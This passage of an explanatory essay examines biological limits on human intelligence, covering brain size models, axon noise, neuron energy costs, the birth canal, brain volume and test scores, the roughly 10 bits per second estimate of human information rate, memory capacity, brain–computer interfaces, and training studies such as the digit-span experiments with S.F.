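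The calculation also extrapolates far beyond its data. The largest brain in the data is the human one, and the peak is at about two and a half times that size. Hofman assumes that a larger brain would keep the same design, but he allows that new structures or more specialised areas could evolve.

Other researchers have reached similar figures by different methods, one of which is based on the folds of the cortex. If a mouse's brain grew to human size without changing shape, its cortex would cover about 480 cm², whereas a human cortex covers about 2,000 cm² because it is folded. Axons enter and leave each fold through an opening at its base, and these openings become narrower as the number of folds increases. Prothero and Sundsten calculated in 1984 that the total area of the openings would be greatest in a brain of 2,800 cm³.

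Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick described the human brain as at or near its limit. They modelled its processing more directly, from how densely neurons connect and how fast axons conduct signals. They found that the best brain size was about twice the present one, and that the human brain already performs within 20 to 30 per cent of the best possible level. If they are right, doubling the brain's size would improve its processing by only 25 to 43 per cent.

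In all three calculations, the best brain size is two to three times the present one. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three assume a brain laid out much like ours.

### How thin an axon can be

A brain could also fit in more neurons if they were smaller, but very thin axons are prone to noise. An axon carries an electrical pulse, or *spike*, by opening ion channels, which are tiny protein valves that let charged atoms through its wall. Heat makes these valves open and shut at random. A thick axon has so many of them that one stray opening makes no difference, but in a very thin axon it can set off a false spike.

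In *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, Faisal and Laughlin (2007) simulated the effect of random ion channel activity, because recording from inside such thin fibres is very difficult. They sent the same input down a model axon many times, so any difference between runs had to come from the channels. In an axon 0.2 micrometres wide, stray spikes appeared about once a second. The timing of genuine spikes also drifted, and after two millimetres each spike carried about 2.6 bits of information instead of 3.5. Fewer than one spike in a hundred disappeared. Axons wider than 0.5 micrometres were reliable, but below about 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres stray spikes became so frequent that communication broke down.

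Simon Laughlin told Scientific American that axons become "impossibly noisy" at a higher threshold, about 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres. The lower threshold fits the anatomy better, because one very common type of axon in the cerebellum averages 0.2 micrometres and some of the fibres that carry pain signals are only 0.1 micrometres wide.

A denser brain is possible, but it would be slower or less accurate, or would use more energy. The axons that make local connections in the cortex average about 0.3 micrometres in width. In principle they could shrink to a third of that before communication failed, which would free eight-ninths of the space they fill. But their signals would travel at less than 60 per cent of the present speed and arrive with more errors. Stiffer ion channels would open by chance less often and so cause fewer errors, but neurons would use more energy to open them.

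In *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding*, Sengupta, Faisal and colleagues (2013) simulated neurons of different sizes and found that larger ones conveyed more information per spike but used more energy for each bit. At 50 spikes a second, a cell 8 micrometres across conveyed 3.5 bits per spike and a cell 2 micrometres across conveyed 1.5. Because of this tradeoff, which Sengupta and colleagues call a law of diminishing returns, spreading information over many small neurons is more energy-efficient than concentrating it in a few large ones.

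Laughlin, who worked on both sets of simulations, takes the same view of whole brains. He doubts that brain function has a hard limit like the speed of light, and told Scientific American, "It becomes less and less worthwhile the more you invest in it." If he is right, biological intelligence has no sharp ceiling, but each improvement takes more resources than the last, and a species stops improving when the next gain no longer justifies them. Engineers meet similar noise when they shrink transistors, but they can switch technologies, while evolution has to modify parts that animals have had for half a billion years.

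### What neurons cost to feed

An adult's brain makes up about 2 per cent of body weight and uses about 20 per cent of the energy the body spends at rest. In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, Herculano-Houzel (2011) compared mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and people, and found that human neurons use no more energy than those of the other species. The heaviest of these brains weighs about 3,600 times as much as the lightest, yet average glucose use per neuron differed by a factor of only 1.4. A billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day in any of these species, so the human brain uses a lot of energy because it has a great many neurons.

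A brain with 86 billion neurons uses 516 kilocalories a day, or about 25 watts. These figures are approximate. Hofman puts the brain's power at about 15 watts, and Goriely argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024) that the true number of neurons could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion.

The steady energy use per neuron matters for the argument about limits because it means that a brain's total energy use rises only in proportion to its number of neurons. Neurons in the cortex use more than the average, at about 15.5 kilocalories a day per billion, but doubling the 16 billion in a human cortex would still take only about 250 extra kilocalories a day.

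Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, argue that great apes cannot eat enough raw food to support both a large body and a large number of neurons. When fruit is scarce, female orangutans eat at most about 1,800 kilocalories a day and lose weight, and doubling their neurons would require another 180. According to National Geographic's *Why don't apes have bigger brains?*, the researchers calculated that *Homo erectus*, with about 62 billion neurons, would have needed more than eight hours a day to eat enough raw food. They think cooking solved the problem, since cooked food yields more calories and takes less time to chew.

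Karin Isler, who studies the evolution of brain size, was not convinced, and told National Geographic that the argument rests mainly on gorillas, which have to spend longer feeding because they eat a lot of leaves. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (2016) raises a related objection, that the calculation ignores early humans eating more meat and fat. On either view, food limited what human ancestors could evolve, but it is a much weaker limit for people who now have plenty to eat.

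Neuron counts also show why brain size is a poor guide to ability across species. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found that an African elephant's brain is about three times as large as a human brain and has 257 billion neurons. But 251 billion of them are in the cerebellum, leaving about 6 billion in the rest of the brain.

In rodents, neurons get larger as brains get larger, while in primates they stay about the same size. A rodent with 100 billion neurons would therefore need a brain weighing 45 kilograms, about thirty times as much as a human one. Someone who had studied only rodents would have concluded, correctly for rodents, that no animal of our size could have so many neurons. Hofman's limit may likewise be correct for primates without showing what a different arrangement of neurons could do.

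### Does the birth canal set the limit?

Muehlhauser's list of limits included the size of skull that can fit through a primate's birth canal. The idea comes from the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn, who proposed in 1960 that walking upright had favoured a narrow pelvis while larger brains favoured a wide one. He called this conflict the *obstetrical dilemma*. He thought humans had evolved to be born at an earlier stage of development, which eased the conflict by leaving much of the brain's growth until after birth.

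According to a rival, metabolic hypothesis, the mother's energy supply sets the limit. Labour begins when the fetus needs about as much energy as she can provide, so a wider pelvis alone would not lead to bigger-brained babies. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* (2025) objects that mothers reach their highest sustained energy use while breastfeeding, not during pregnancy. The two explanations may also be connected. *Organ Size and Metabolic Rate Co‐Vary with Dimensions of the Obstetric Pelvis* (2026) links the size of the birth canal to metabolism, which suggests that the two did not evolve independently.

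*The genetic architecture of and evolutionary constraints on the human pelvic form* (Xu, Kun and colleagues, 2025) is the largest genetic study of the question, with pelvic measurements from body scans of 31,115 people in UK Biobank, a health database of British volunteers. Women with narrower birth canals were more likely to have had obstructed labour or an emergency caesarean, as Washburn would have expected. People with wider canals had less back pain, but they walked a little more slowly and had more hip arthritis, incontinence and prolapse, in which pelvic organs slip out of place.

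Xu and colleagues found no link between the shape of the pelvis and the length of pregnancy, which counts against the idea that a tight pelvis led to earlier births. They also found that genes associated with wider heads tend to occur with genes for wider birth canals. Head and canal seem to have evolved together, so the current width of the canal is not a fixed limit on future head size.

Research published in 2026 continues to revise the explanation for why the birth canal is not wider. The University of Vienna's *Rethinking the obstetrical dilemma* (2026) describes evidence that wider hips barely change the total energy needed for walking but considerably strain certain hip muscles. Other researchers emphasise the pelvic floor, the sheet of muscle that holds up the abdominal organs, because a wider opening puts more load on it. *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion*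 supports them with fossil evidence. The pelvises of Neanderthal women closely resembled those of modern women in the parts that matter for birth but differed in the parts that matter for walking. If walking had kept the birth canal narrow, one would expect the two to have changed together.

A tight fit at birth also doesn't show that a species has reached a maximum of intelligence. Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues compared newborn heads with birth canals across the primates, using measurements suited to each species (*Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, 2026). Humans had the tightest fit of any ape, but several other primates had a tighter one. In squirrel monkeys, whose adult brains weigh about 22 grams, the newborn's head can be larger than the bony canal, depending on which way the head is facing.

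The strongest reason to doubt that birth limits adult brain size is that most of the brain's growth happens afterwards. A newborn's brain has roughly a third of its adult volume. A species could evolve larger adult brains by growing them for longer in childhood, and Hofman thinks the human brain could expand further without a radical change in how it develops before birth.

Brain growth after birth is not limited by the width of the pelvis, but someone has to supply a lot of energy for it over several years. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts the brain's share of resting energy at about 87 per cent in a newborn and 44 per cent in a five-year-old, although Scientific American gives 65 per cent for newborns.

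The need to fit inside a skull is a weak explanation for why brains are limited. A brain that could outgrow the skull would still have longer distances, extra wiring and noise, and one the size of a room would be very slow. Large computers have long connections too, but their signals travel much faster.

### Brain volume and test scores

People with larger brains do slightly better on tests of thinking, as we would expect if space in the skull held people back. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) compared brain scans with scores on four short tests: completing patterns, matching symbols to digits, solving verbal and numerical puzzles, and joining numbers and letters in alternating order. The study combined the scores into one measure of general intelligence. It covered 18,426 people aged 44 to 81 who had a scan and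 at least one test score, though far fewer had taken all four.

One study found a correlation of 0.276 between total brain volume and general intelligence, after adjusting for age and sex. Brain volume therefore accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation in intelligence between people (0.276 squared is 0.076). On a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, someone whose brain was one standard deviation larger than average would be expected to score about 104. Of two people of the same age and sex picked at random, the one with the larger brain would have the higher score about 59 times in 100, assuming that both measures follow a bell curve.

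Other research gives similar or slightly lower correlations between brain volume and intelligence. Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2020), in *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci*, cite a review of 88 studies that found a correlation of 0.24, and conclude that brain volume is not a good predictor of intelligence. They also found that some genes influence both.

The correlation between brain volume and intelligence is hard to explain by size alone. Men's brains are on average about 1.4 standard deviations larger than women's, yet the sexes differ little or not at all in average intelligence. If volume had the same effect between the sexes as within them, men would score almost six IQ points higher. Something about how brains are organised must compensate for the difference in size.

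Some of the correlation may also reflect ageing. Cox and colleagues found that several measures of grey and white matter together accounted for 13.6 per cent of the variation in intelligence among older participants, but 5.4 per cent among the middle-aged. Brains shrink and deteriorate at different rates in later life, so a scan at seventy reflects both how large a person's brain was originally and what they have lost since.

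These data cannot test Hofman's model. The average brain in the Biobank study measured about 1,170 cm³, with a standard deviation of about 111 cm³, so a brain of 3,500 cm³ would be about 21 standard deviations above average, far larger than anyone's. Hofman's model also compares species, whereas the study compares people. A small advantage for larger brains within our species is compatible with a peak at 3,500 cm³, a peak somewhere else, or no peak at all.

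The models of the largest useful brain also have little bearing on whether people fall short of their potential. They don't estimate what a brain of about 1,350 cm³ can learn, and studying can't enlarge a brain to 3,500 cm³.

The human brain seems unlikely to run out of storage in a lifetime. Hofman cites an estimate that it can store 1.25 × 10¹² bytes, or 10¹³ bits. A recent estimate puts the throughput of human behaviour at 10 bits a second. Someone who took in information at that rate would gather about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ bits in the 1.7 billion waking seconds of an eighty-year life, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the brain's estimated capacity. Both estimates are very rough, and the rate at which people act may be quite different from the rate at which they remember. But an eighty-year-old would run out of room only if the storage estimate were more than five hundred times too high, or the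 intake rate that many times too low.

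## Laboratory measurements of human memory and information rate

If people take in only 10 bits a second, they cannot fill their brains in an eighty-year life. Psychologists began measuring such rates in the early 1950s, soon after the mathematician Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948. They also measured how much a person can keep in mind at once, and found that bits are a poor unit for it.

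### Seven items, or perhaps four

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller reviewed experiments in which people heard a list once and tried to repeat it. Most adults managed seven items, give or take two. They could repeat about nine binary digits, with one bit each, or about five words drawn from a list of a thousand, with about ten bits each. The five words contain more than five times as much information as the nine digits.

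Miller concluded that working memory holds a limited number of *chunks*, or familiar units, however much information each contains. An English speaker remembers "table" as one chunk, while someone who doesn't speak English has to remember a string of sounds. Xie and Alanwar (2026) note in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that chess masters remember positions in chunks that novices lack.

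Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that seven was too high an estimate. People in the older experiments could repeat the list silently or group the digits into pairs, as most of us do with telephone numbers. When experimenters prevent this, for example by showing several coloured squares too briefly for anyone to name them, adults usually remember three to five. Many psychologists now put the basic limit at about four.

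Neither number determines how much information a person can work with, because people can learn to fit more into each chunk. Four familiar theorems contain far more information than four random digits, and some people have extended their digit spans well beyond seven through training.

### Harder choices take longer

In 1952 William Hick asked people to watch a set of lamps and press the key that matched whichever one lit up. Their reaction times rose in a regular way with the number of lamps, n:

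reaction time = a + b × log₂(n)

Here a is the time needed to see any lamp and move a finger, and b is the extra time for each bit. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment a year later and found a rate of about 5 bits per second, so each doubling of the number of lamps adds about a fifth of a second.

Paul Fitts applied the same idea to movement in 1954. He asked people to move a hand quickly back and forth between two targets, and defined the difficulty of each movement in bits as log₂(2D/W), where D is the distance between the targets and W is their width. Targets 16 centimetres apart and 2 centimetres wide give log₂(16), or 4 bits. Narrowing them to 1 centimetre adds one bit. In short bursts, practised people reached 10 to 12 bits per second on all four of Fitts's tasks.

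*Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) found that people do not always process information at a constant speed. Both earlier experiments had suggested that they do, so that a harder task takes longer but does not raise the rate. Lam and Zénon asked 11 people to follow a moving target with a joystick. People can follow a predictable target partly from memory, so the researchers needed to separate prediction from the use of new information. They measured each person's visual reaction time, usually 230 to 270 milliseconds, and calculated how much the target's position before that delay revealed about the person's current movement, beyond what the person's own earlier movements already revealed.

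On this measure, people used about 1 bit per second when the target was most predictable and up to 12 when it was least predictable. Lam and Zénon suggest that people put in effort only where it improves their performance. If so, a low rate on an easy task is not evidence of a limit, and only demanding tasks can show people's maximum rate.

The rate also depends on what researchers count. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain a display was and how long people could see it. They estimated that cognitive control, the processes by which people select and prioritise information, has a capacity of only 3 to 4 bits per second.

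Doing two tasks at once does not overcome the limit. Suppose someone has to press a key when they hear a tone and name a letter that appears a tenth of a second later. They name the letter late, and the closer together the two signals come, the longer the delay. Psychologists call this delay the *psychological refractory period*. People can hear the tone and see the letter at the same time, so the delay seems to arise because they choose the two responses one after the other. *Artificial Stupidity* lists the delay as one of three bottlenecks in the brain. The others are the small capacity of visual short-term memory and the attentional blink, in which people often miss the second of two things shown in quick succession.

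### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, gathered measurements of this kind from nearly a century of research and added some from competitive games. They concluded that people act, perceive and think at about 10 bits per second. Their main example is an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

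The value of one bit per character comes from Shannon. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each would carry log₂(27), or about 4.75 bits, but English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. In 1951 Shannon asked people to guess passages one character at a time, and from their mistakes he estimated that each character carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. The typist's rate is therefore between 6 and 13 bits per second. Typists rely on the predictability of English, and slow down sharply when copying random characters.

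Most people type more slowly. The New York Times (2024) describes a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers, who averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter to the task. Hitting the wrong key changes the text, but holding a key down for 92 milliseconds rather than 91 does not. They write the information rate as

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is the uncertainty about what the person will do in the next second. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. When a typist makes no mistakes, H(A|C) is zero, because anyone who can see the manuscript knows which key comes next.

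People who are only looking and memorising are about as slow as typists, which suggests that the typist's fingers are not the bottleneck. In blindfold Rubik's cube contests, the competitor studies the scrambled cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. In 2023 Tommy Cherry studied a cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A deck of cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and the record-holder in 2018 memorised one in 12.74 seconds. Meister told The Transmitter, in *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck, because perception and movement run at similar rates.

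| Activity | Basis of Zheng and Meister's figure | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in five minutes | 4.9 |
| Choosing among lamps | Reaction times | About 5 |
| Expert typing | 10 characters a second | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
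| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters a second | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | Speech recordings | 39 |
| Recognising drawings | About two objects in half a second | 30–50 |

The highest figure is ten times the lowest, which is a wide range for something described as a single speed limit. But the three highest are probably too high:

- **Reading.** The figure comes from how long the eyes pause and how many letters each pause covers. Xie and Alanwar cite an average speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction, which is about 20 bits per second.
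- **Speech.** The figure of 39 does not allow for much of the redundancy in language, as Zheng and Meister acknowledge.
- **Drawings.** People saw 16 drawings for half a second and most could name two. If each was one of a thousand possible nouns, they gained 20 bits. They may have gone on working out what they had seen after the drawings disappeared, in which case half a second is too short.

At least one of the low figures also seems wrong. Zheng and Meister give about 7 bits per second for top Tetris players, who place three or four pieces a second. They allow up to 36 placements for each piece, or 5.2 bits, so the upper bound should be between 16 and 21 bits per second. They describe many of their numbers as rough, and a range of about 5 to 20 bits per second seems a fairer summary than 10.

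### How much reaches the senses

A cone, one of the light-sensitive cells for daytime vision, can signal about 100 distinguishable levels of light, with a bandwidth of about 20 cycles per second. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel gives it a capacity of 20 × log₂(100²), or about 270 bits per second. An eye has about six million cones, so together they can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister divide a billion by ten to get 100 million, which they call the *sifting number*. Meister describes it as "the largest unexplained number in brain science".

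The ratio depends on where one measures. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each sends 50 spikes a second at 2 bits per spike, the nerve carries 100 million bits per second. Xie and Alanwar cite a lower estimate of about 10 million, based on recordings from guinea pig retinas. These figures give a ratio of between one million and ten million at the optic nerve, where the eye has already filtered out some of the information.

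Nobody knows why people are so slow, but a shortage of neurons seems unlikely to be the reason. In one realistic simulation, a circuit of 2,000 neurons could make simple decisions, and hundreds of these circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. A single cortical neuron can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person. Yet even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. Zheng and Meister speculate that the brain needs its billions of neurons to switch rapidly between small tasks, as a driver does when looking from the road to the mirror to the speedometer.

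The body may also influence how fast the brain works. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026), mammalian brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution, while their electrical rhythms stayed at similar frequencies. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki suggests that the rhythms stayed similar because muscle proteins changed little, so commands still had to reach the muscles in about the same time. If he is right, a larger brain would not necessarily be faster.

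### Four gigabytes in, fifty terabytes of room

Most neuroscientists think the brain stores memories by changing the strength of its synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Zheng and Meister estimate the brain's storage capacity by multiplying about 10¹⁴ synapses by 5 bits each, which gives 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or roughly 50 terabytes.

A person who absorbed 10 bits every second, day and night, for a hundred years would take in about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. At the card record of 17.7 bits per second, the figure would be about 7 gigabytes. The human genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes of inherited information. The total is about one ten-thousandth of the estimated storage.

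By this count, a lifetime is far too short for a person to fill their memory. To fill 5 × 10¹⁴ bits of capacity in 1.7 billion waking seconds, they would have to store about 300,000 bits every second.

Zheng and Meister call 50 terabytes a vast overestimate of the brain's storage capacity, because it assumes that every combination of synaptic strengths would produce a working brain. Synapses also have to control breathing, sight and balance, so they are not all free to store facts. The brain may also store information inefficiently, for example by keeping many copies. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, thinks that different memories must overlap heavily, much as a hologram spreads each part of an image over the whole plate. For these reasons, the small amount of memory measured in the laboratory does not imply that nearly all of the brain is wasted.

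Cook also describes reasons to doubt that synapses hold lasting memories. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, most of the small spines on which synapses form are replaced every two weeks. Fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it after metamorphosis, even though the relevant synapses break down in the process. If long-term memories are stored somewhere else, such as in the cell nucleus, the figure of 50 terabytes is not a measure of long-term memory capacity.

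### What the estimate may leave out

The evidence for photographic memory, which would be an obvious counterexample, is weak. One artist is famous for drawing whole cities after a helicopter flight. If he saw a thousand buildings in 45 minutes and drew each correctly in one of a thousand styles, he would have taken in 10,000 bits in 2,700 seconds, or about 4 bits per second. In 1970, researchers reported that one woman could combine two patterns of random dots seen on different days, which would have required about 100 bits per second, but no supporting studies have followed.

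Most people see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, but they feel that they see a whole scene in detail at a glance because they can look at any part of it whenever they like. Zheng and Meister suggest testing this impression by asking the guests at a dinner party to close their eyes and describe the room.

A more serious objection is that the estimate leaves out unconscious control of movement. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". In a published Comment, which Xie and Alanwar summarise, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that unconscious movement control engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of the information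 a person processes. Xie and Alanwar accept this limit on the estimate and apply the 10-bit figure only to language, reading and deliberate choice.

Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, has put a number on posture. It takes 14 groups of joints, allows each one ten positions, and samples them ten times a second:

14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

This calculation gives too high a figure, for the same reason that counting every keystroke as 4.75 bits does. Joints move together, and a knee's position now is a good predictor of its position a tenth of a second later. The true figure could still be well above 10 bits per second. Lam and Zénon measured up to 12 bits per second for a joystick moving along a single line, and a person crossing rough ground has to correct many joints at once. A good measurement would separate those corrections from predictable movement across the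 whole body.

In Neith's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, an article in Caltech's magazine, Meister responds that people might process much more information unconsciously, but he has seen no evidence of it. He would like to see proof that someone has learned something, or responded to something, much faster than expected without being aware of it. Walking is probably an example of such a response, though nobody has measured it in the same way as typing. But learning matters more than walking to the question of what people can come to know, and fast unconscious learning is harder to demonstrate.

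Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta, starts from the eye and gets a far larger total. In an interview published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimated that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes per second and that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 megabytes ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

At 10 bits per second, the same 16,000 hours would supply only 72 megabytes. LeCun concludes that most of what we know comes from observing and interacting with the physical world, not from language.

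His later estimate, in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, is that the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, a tenth of the earlier figure. The earlier total corresponds to about 160 million bits per second and the later one to about 14 million, which are close to the two estimates for the optic nerve.

LeCun counts the data that arrives along the optic nerve, while Zheng and Meister count the information a person can be shown to have used. A child can't keep all the data that arrives. At 20 megabytes per second, it would fill 50 terabytes of storage in about 700 hours, or roughly two months of a small child's waking life. Much of what a child sees is also repetitive. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives a great deal of data but has almost nothing new to learn from it.

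Children learn things visually that no typing test would detect, such as how objects fall and when a cup is likely to spill. Zheng and Meister argue that unconscious visual learning amounts to very little, citing an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, so even if their brains adapted perfectly, they learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. But learning which way lines usually run is far simpler than learning how liquids and faces behave, and nobody has worked out how many bits that more complex knowledge contains.

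If unconscious learning made the true rate a thousand times higher, at 10,000 bits per second, a waking lifetime would supply 1.7 × 10¹³ bits. That would fill about 3 per cent of the storage Zheng and Meister estimate but exceed Hofman's much lower estimate of 10¹³ bits. The conclusion that people run out of time to learn before they run out of storage is therefore secure for facts they deliberately learn, but less secure for everything they pick up by watching.

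### Would a brain–computer interface help?

A brain–computer interface records brain activity and turns it into commands or text. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink exists to give people a high-bandwidth connection to computers, because communicating through fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate through such a connection at about 10 bits per second, and that he could use a telephone instead. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist not involved in their study, told Scientific American, in *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" could overcome the limit.

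Current brain-computer interfaces are slower than that. An implant described in 2021 decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second at Shannon's rate of about one bit per character. Another, described in 2023, decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second. Live in the Future describes a result published in March 2026 in which a man with tetraplegia typed 110 characters a minute, or about 1.8 bits per second, by imagining tapping keys.

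Devices that need no surgery tend to be slower still. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured pointing in bits per second, as Fitts did. People reached 0.32 to 0.47 with the interface and 4.78 to 6.37 with a mouse.

Another method, the P300 speller, flashes groups of letters on a grid and detects the brain's response when the letter a person wants lights up. According to *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models*, each choice from a grid of 36 characters carries 5.17 bits and takes at least 1.5 seconds, or more realistically 3. This gives at most 3.4 bits per second, and less for ordinary English, whose letters carry about one bit each. Better text prediction would produce more words per minute but not raise the information rate much, because predictable letters carry little information.

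These devices could make a great difference to someone who cannot speak or move. But they do not test Zheng and Meister's prediction, because all of them are slower than ordinary conversation. To test it, someone who can already talk and type normally would have to use an implant on a task with right and wrong answers. If that person could sustain 100 bits per second, the prediction would be wrong.

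Jiang gives a reason to expect smaller gains. More electrodes let a computer decode more brain activity, but the person still has to decide which of the decoded material they want to communicate. A speech implant, for example, has to distinguish words someone wants to say from words they are reading silently or have decided to keep to themselves. As the implant decodes more, the user's choices increasingly limit how fast they can communicate.

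Jiang leaves open the possibility that people have a faster inner stream of plans or meanings, since nearly all the measurements depend on the body. Zheng and Meister's best evidence against it is the game of Twenty Questions. A player can think of any one of about a million things within a few seconds, which is 20 bits, or at most 10 bits per second. This measures how fast someone can settle on one thing, so it does not rule out a good deal of other thinking at the same time.

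Sending information into the brain is no easier. After decades of work on electrical implants in the eye, every recipient was still legally blind. Zheng and Meister think a computer that describes the scene aloud would be more useful, because people extract only a few bits per second from what they see. Jiang doubts that an implant could install a physical skill such as playing the piano. A pianist's brain activity suits that pianist's own hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes, so someone who received a copy would still have to practise.

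## Training experiments that test how far a person can improve

In 1869 Francis Galton, a pioneer in the study of heredity, wrote that a man who begins physical training may at first think there is hardly any limit to how much his muscles can improve. Then his daily gains shrink and finally stop, and his best performance becomes "a rigidly determinate quantity". Galton thought the same was true of mental training, and that heredity sets each person's maximum.

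People learning an instrument or a language make smaller gains over time, but they may not have reached their maximum when the gains stop. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993) argued in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* that people often stop improving well below their best because ordinary experience does not push them further. They get past this apparent limit through *deliberate practice*, effortful exercises that a teacher or the learner designs to improve performance.

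Some of the oldest evidence comes from telegraph operators. In the 1890s William Bryan and Noble Harter studied people learning to receive Morse code and found long plateaus during which they seemed unable to improve. The learners got past these plateaus by reorganising the skill. Even very experienced operators became much faster when a promotion depended on it. In 1958 Fred Keller found that better training could avoid the plateaus.

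Typesetters with about ten years' experience raised their output by 58 to 97 per cent over 20 weeks when a bonus scheme rewarded them for it. The winning speed at the world typing championship rose from 82 words a minute in 1904 to 147 in 1923, though better typewriters may explain part of the rise. The psychologist Edward Thorndike thought most adults stay below their best because they have too many other things to improve, don't know how to practise, or "do not really care enough about improving".

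Ericsson and colleagues accepted that some inherited traits matter. Being tall helps in basketball and hinders in gymnastics, and training can't change a person's height. But they found few comparable traits for mental skills. They thought heredity mainly affects how active and emotional people are, and so perhaps how much practice they can tolerate. Galton had counted eagerness and the power to work hard as part of natural ability, so the two views overlap. They differ over whether a person who works hard for long enough reaches a fixed maximum.

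### The student who learned to remember 79 digits

In the late 1970s, Ericsson and the psychologist William Chase tested this on memory for digits. They recruited Steve Faloon, known in the research as S.F. Ericsson recalled in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* that Faloon was about as typical an undergraduate as they could have hoped to find. An experimenter read out random digits at one per second, and S.F. tried to repeat them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he succeeded and one digit shorter if he failed.

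S.F. started with a digit span of seven, which is normal for an adult. After about six months he could repeat 38 digits. Chase and Ericsson (1979), in *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span*, reported that he had reached 70 after 18 months and slightly more than 200 hours of practice. He reached 79 after more than 230 hours, according to *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), which he co-authored.

S.F. was a very good long-distance runner, and on the fifth day of practice he began to treat groups of digits as running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When a group made no sense as a time, he used an age or a date, remembering 893 as a man aged 89.3 and 1946 as the year after the Second World War ended.

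This trick alone cannot account for 79 digits. If S.F. could hold seven items and each item was a group of four digits, his span should have stopped at 28. He also needed what Chase and Ericsson call a *retrieval structure*, a plan in long-term memory with a place for each group. Before each list, he decided how to divide it, for instance into two groups of four digits, two groups of three, and a few final digits that he simply repeated to himself. As he heard each group, he linked it to its place in the plan. To recall the list, he went through the places in order.

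S.F.'s progress stalled twice. The first time, at about 18 digits, he had trouble keeping track of more than three or four groups, so he combined them into larger groups. The second time, he had too many groups within each larger one, so he added another level. Timing tests support this account. When the experimenters named one group and asked for its neighbour, he took 4.4 seconds if the two were in the same larger group and 10 seconds if they were not.

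Chase and Ericsson taught S.F.'s system to another runner, who after about 75 hours was ahead of where S.F. had been at the same stage. A woman who practised for about 100 hours invented her own system based on dates and times of day, but she formed her groups as she went along and never developed a retrieval structure. She stopped improving at about 18 digits, or four groups, and eventually lost interest and quit.

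Chase and Ericsson did not think all this practice had enlarged S.F.'s working memory. His groups almost never had more than four digits, and after early trouble combining five groups, he never combined more than four. When the digits he repeated to himself reached six, he split them into threes. A larger working memory should also have let him remember more letters, but when the experimenters switched from digits to letters for one session after three months of practice, his span fell back to about six consonants.

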